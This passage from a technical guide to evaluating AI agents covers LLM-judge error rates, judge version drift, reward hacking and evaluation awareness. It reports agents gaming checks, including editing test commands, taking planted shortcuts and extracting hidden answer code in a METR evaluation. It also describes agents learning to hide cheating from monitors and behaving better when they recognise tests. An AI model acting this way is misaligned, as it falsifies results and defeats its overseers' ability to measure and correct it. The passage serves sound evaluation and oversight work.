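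The estimate of 4% depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity is 93%, the true rate is 1.4%, and if it is 97%, the true rate is 6.5%. Even 500 labelled good sessions leave a margin of about ±2 points on the specificity. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a random sample would need about 1,000 sessions to include 40 bad ones. The team can add known bad sessions, but those are often the easiest to notice, which inflates the measured sensitivity.

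Calibration may not carry over to another agent either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration for two models can bias or even reverse the comparison. For example, if a new version of the agent writes shorter reports, the judge might wrongly flag 8% of its good sessions instead of 5%. With the old calibration, the estimated rate of bad sessions would then rise from 4% to nearly 8%, although the agent was no worse.

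### When the judge model changes

Replacing the judge can create the same illusion. Suppose the new judge catches 90% of bad sessions but clears only 90% of good ones. It flags 13.2% of sessions, where the old judge flagged 8% of the same set, so the chart shows a sharp decline even though the agent hasn't changed. To expose this measurement drift, the team runs both judges on a fixed set of labelled sessions. Out of 500 good sessions, the old judge would flag about 25 and the new one about 50.

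Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are simply stricter than older ones. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, and the direction of Gemma's shift was uncertain. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a tailored comment on each. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 selected proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool.

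They recommend about 200 calls on a fixed set before a new judge goes into use. The right response depends on what has changed:

- If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it.
- If the judge ranks the items differently, the team should rescore the old results or keep the old judge.
- If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores.

The same Mistral update caused no collapse on 48 code reviews, so the fixed set has to resemble the judge's real work.

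A provider can also change the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes labelled items into the judge's normal work. A change in the agent can't affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In 60 simulated streams where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the system under test. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every item raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li tested chat answers and summaries, not agent sessions. When the alarms for the labelled items and the normal work go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in the agent at the same time could go unnoticed until the team rescored the sessions.

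A newer judge or a panel of judges is not necessarily more reliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next. The latest release reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were presented in the opposite order. Taking a majority of five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time.

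### How well judges read agent transcripts

Judges do well on narrow questions they can answer from the transcript. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge and a person each made 941 decisions about Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks, and they agreed on 96%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 coding-agent runs. The judges agreed well with people on checks of file reading and environment damage. They struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions across long logs.

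Judge models do much worse at telling whether the job succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked five judge models, using five kinds of prompt, to separate real successes from false claims of success in transcripts of customer service tasks. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65. Giving one judge the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed the data.

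Part of the difficulty is that success in such tasks depends on the final state of a database. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. Its judge, a small Mistral model with a single prompt, labeled 99.1% of runs as failures. That judge would catch nearly every failed run and still be useless, so a team needs to measure specificity as well as sensitivity.

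Cheating is also hard to see in a transcript. When *BenchShield* (2026) asked a model to identify the runs that had exploited the grader, it classified only 36% of runs correctly, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the runs that had not cheated. The test covered only 40 runs, but it suggests that a judge needs evidence beyond the transcript, such as the grader's code and the recorded outcome.

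Human reviewers miss defects too. Two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. The gate may therefore have let through more than the 23 defects counted.

### Agents that satisfy a check without doing the work

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. Suppose developers train an agent by rewarding it when `make test` succeeds. The agent can earn the reward by repairing the login, but also by editing the test command so that it runs nothing. If the second way is easier, training can reinforce it. Something similar can happen without training, because a team that keeps the highest-scoring harness may keep one that exploits a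 weak grader.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks to see how often agents would take them. The seven agents tested took them in 57% of runs overall, with individual rates from 21% to 76%. Adding a validation rule to the prompt lowered the average only from 60% to 54%, though GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%. Two LLM judges decided which runs counted as reward hacking, so these rates include the judges' errors.

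*hacktrace* (2026) warns that training an agent against a monitor that detects cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour that the monitor penalises. If the monitor then stops detecting cheating, the agent may have stopped cheating or become better at concealing it. A team therefore needs at least one check that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions.

Cheating can make a test score almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

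| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure is too high if METR missed some of the cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

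A team whose agent cheats on some tasks should report how often it cheats and give two scores, one counting those attempts as passes and one counting them as failures. If the two scores are far apart, the team should repair the tasks before comparing versions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, but doesn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour. If an agent skips the tests in 4% of live sessions but only 1% of trials because it recognises the trials, running more of them will make the team more confident in the 1% figure without bringing it closer to the live rate.

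This makes good results harder to interpret. METR took some comfort that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR writes that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether this has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

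### Four replies and their gaps

| Reply | What it helps to catch | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Agents tuned to the known tests | Agents that recognise any test; faults that no task covers |
| Outcome checks | False claims of success | Harmful steps on the way to a good result; outcomes nobody specified |
| Comparing test and live behaviour | Better behaviour in tests | Faults that are equally common in both |
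| Human reading | Unexpected faults and unfair grades | Rare faults; anything the transcript doesn't show |

Hidden tasks, like the reporting tasks in automatic revision, lose their value once a team uses them to make decisions. Outcome checks have to stay out of the agent's reach, so the login check should send its requests from outside the agent's sandbox.

Comparing test and live behaviour requires a check that works equally well on both, such as the assertion about `make test`. A gap could mean that the agent recognises tests or that live repairs are harder, so the team should compare similar repairs. Human review is slow, and Anthropic notes that reviewers get tired and differ from one another.

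Anthropic recommends combining methods so that one catches what another misses. This helps less if the methods miss the same faults. Two checks that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but could still miss 20% if both relied on the agent's closing message. The team can measure the combined miss rate by planting faults and counting how many get past every check.
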